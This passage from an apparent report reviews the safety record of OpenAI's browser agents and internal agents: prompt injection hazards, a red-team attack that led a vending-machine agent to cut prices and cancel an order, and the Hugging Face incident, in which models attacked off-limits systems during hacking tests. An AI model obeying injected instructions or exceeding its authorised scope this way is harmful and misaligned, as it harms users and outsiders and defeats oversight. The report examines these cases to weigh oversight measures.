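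OpenAI has learned from some outside failures. It promised stricter confirmations after Operator bought the eggs, started a programme that rewarded people for reporting flaws in ChatGPT agent, and studied the email attack that researchers reported in 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks it knew of on ChatGPT failed because the model refused. It did not say how many attacks it had seen or how many had worked.

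OpenAI had good reason to withhold some information, such as the details of attacks it left out of ChatGPT agent's system card to avoid helping future attackers. But it could still publish simple counts, such as how often people in watch mode stopped the agent. If they almost never stopped it and few errors slipped past them, that would be strong evidence that requiring them to watch wasted their time. Users of the cloud browser have lost a valuable safeguard if people stopped the agent often.

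OpenAI has published this kind of comparison for another safeguard. It used to give its models extra instructions to be careful not to overwrite users' files and data. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to be careful without those instructions so that they could work more independently. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites but equally good at finishing difficult tasks without causing any. Readers can use these results to judge whether the trade was reasonable, but they have no such comparison for watch mode.

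### Incidents in consumer products and inside OpenAI

There are few public records of harm from OpenAI's consumer browser agents, and the clearest case is still Fowler's egg order. After OpenAI's warning about Atlas in December 2025, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 2025) classed prompt injection as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm.

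A short record is some evidence that serious failures are rare, but some may go unnoticed. People usually notice an unwanted delivery, but they may never learn that an agent leaked their email. Attacks on working agents are also possible. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack a live AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attack made the agent cut prices to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. This was a test on a different product from Operator and ChatGPT agent, but the vending machine agent controlled real stock.

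OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 involved internal agents, not Operator, ChatGPT agent or their successors. One of them, which became known as the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models, arose from OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult cybersecurity problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists it among cases where AI systems carried out unauthorised cyber activity after being told only to complete a security test.

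These agents were working on hacking problems, so the incident is not evidence that a shopping agent would break into anything. It is somewhat relevant to whether newer models can be trusted with less supervision, because Astra also runs dots. The test results on that question conflict. In OpenAI's version of the hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked off-limits systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In the institute's simulations, with Astra's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5.

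OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by increasing human oversight of its own agents. It required monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the work, and it restricted new models to limited internal use at first. OpenAI says it paused a large training run until the new requirements were in place, then restarted it on 28 August 2026. Three days before the restart, it had let the cloud browser work in customers' signed-in accounts with nobody watching. The risks were different because an internal agent with hacking skills could harm many outsiders, while a mistake in the cloud browser would mostly affect the person who gave it the task.
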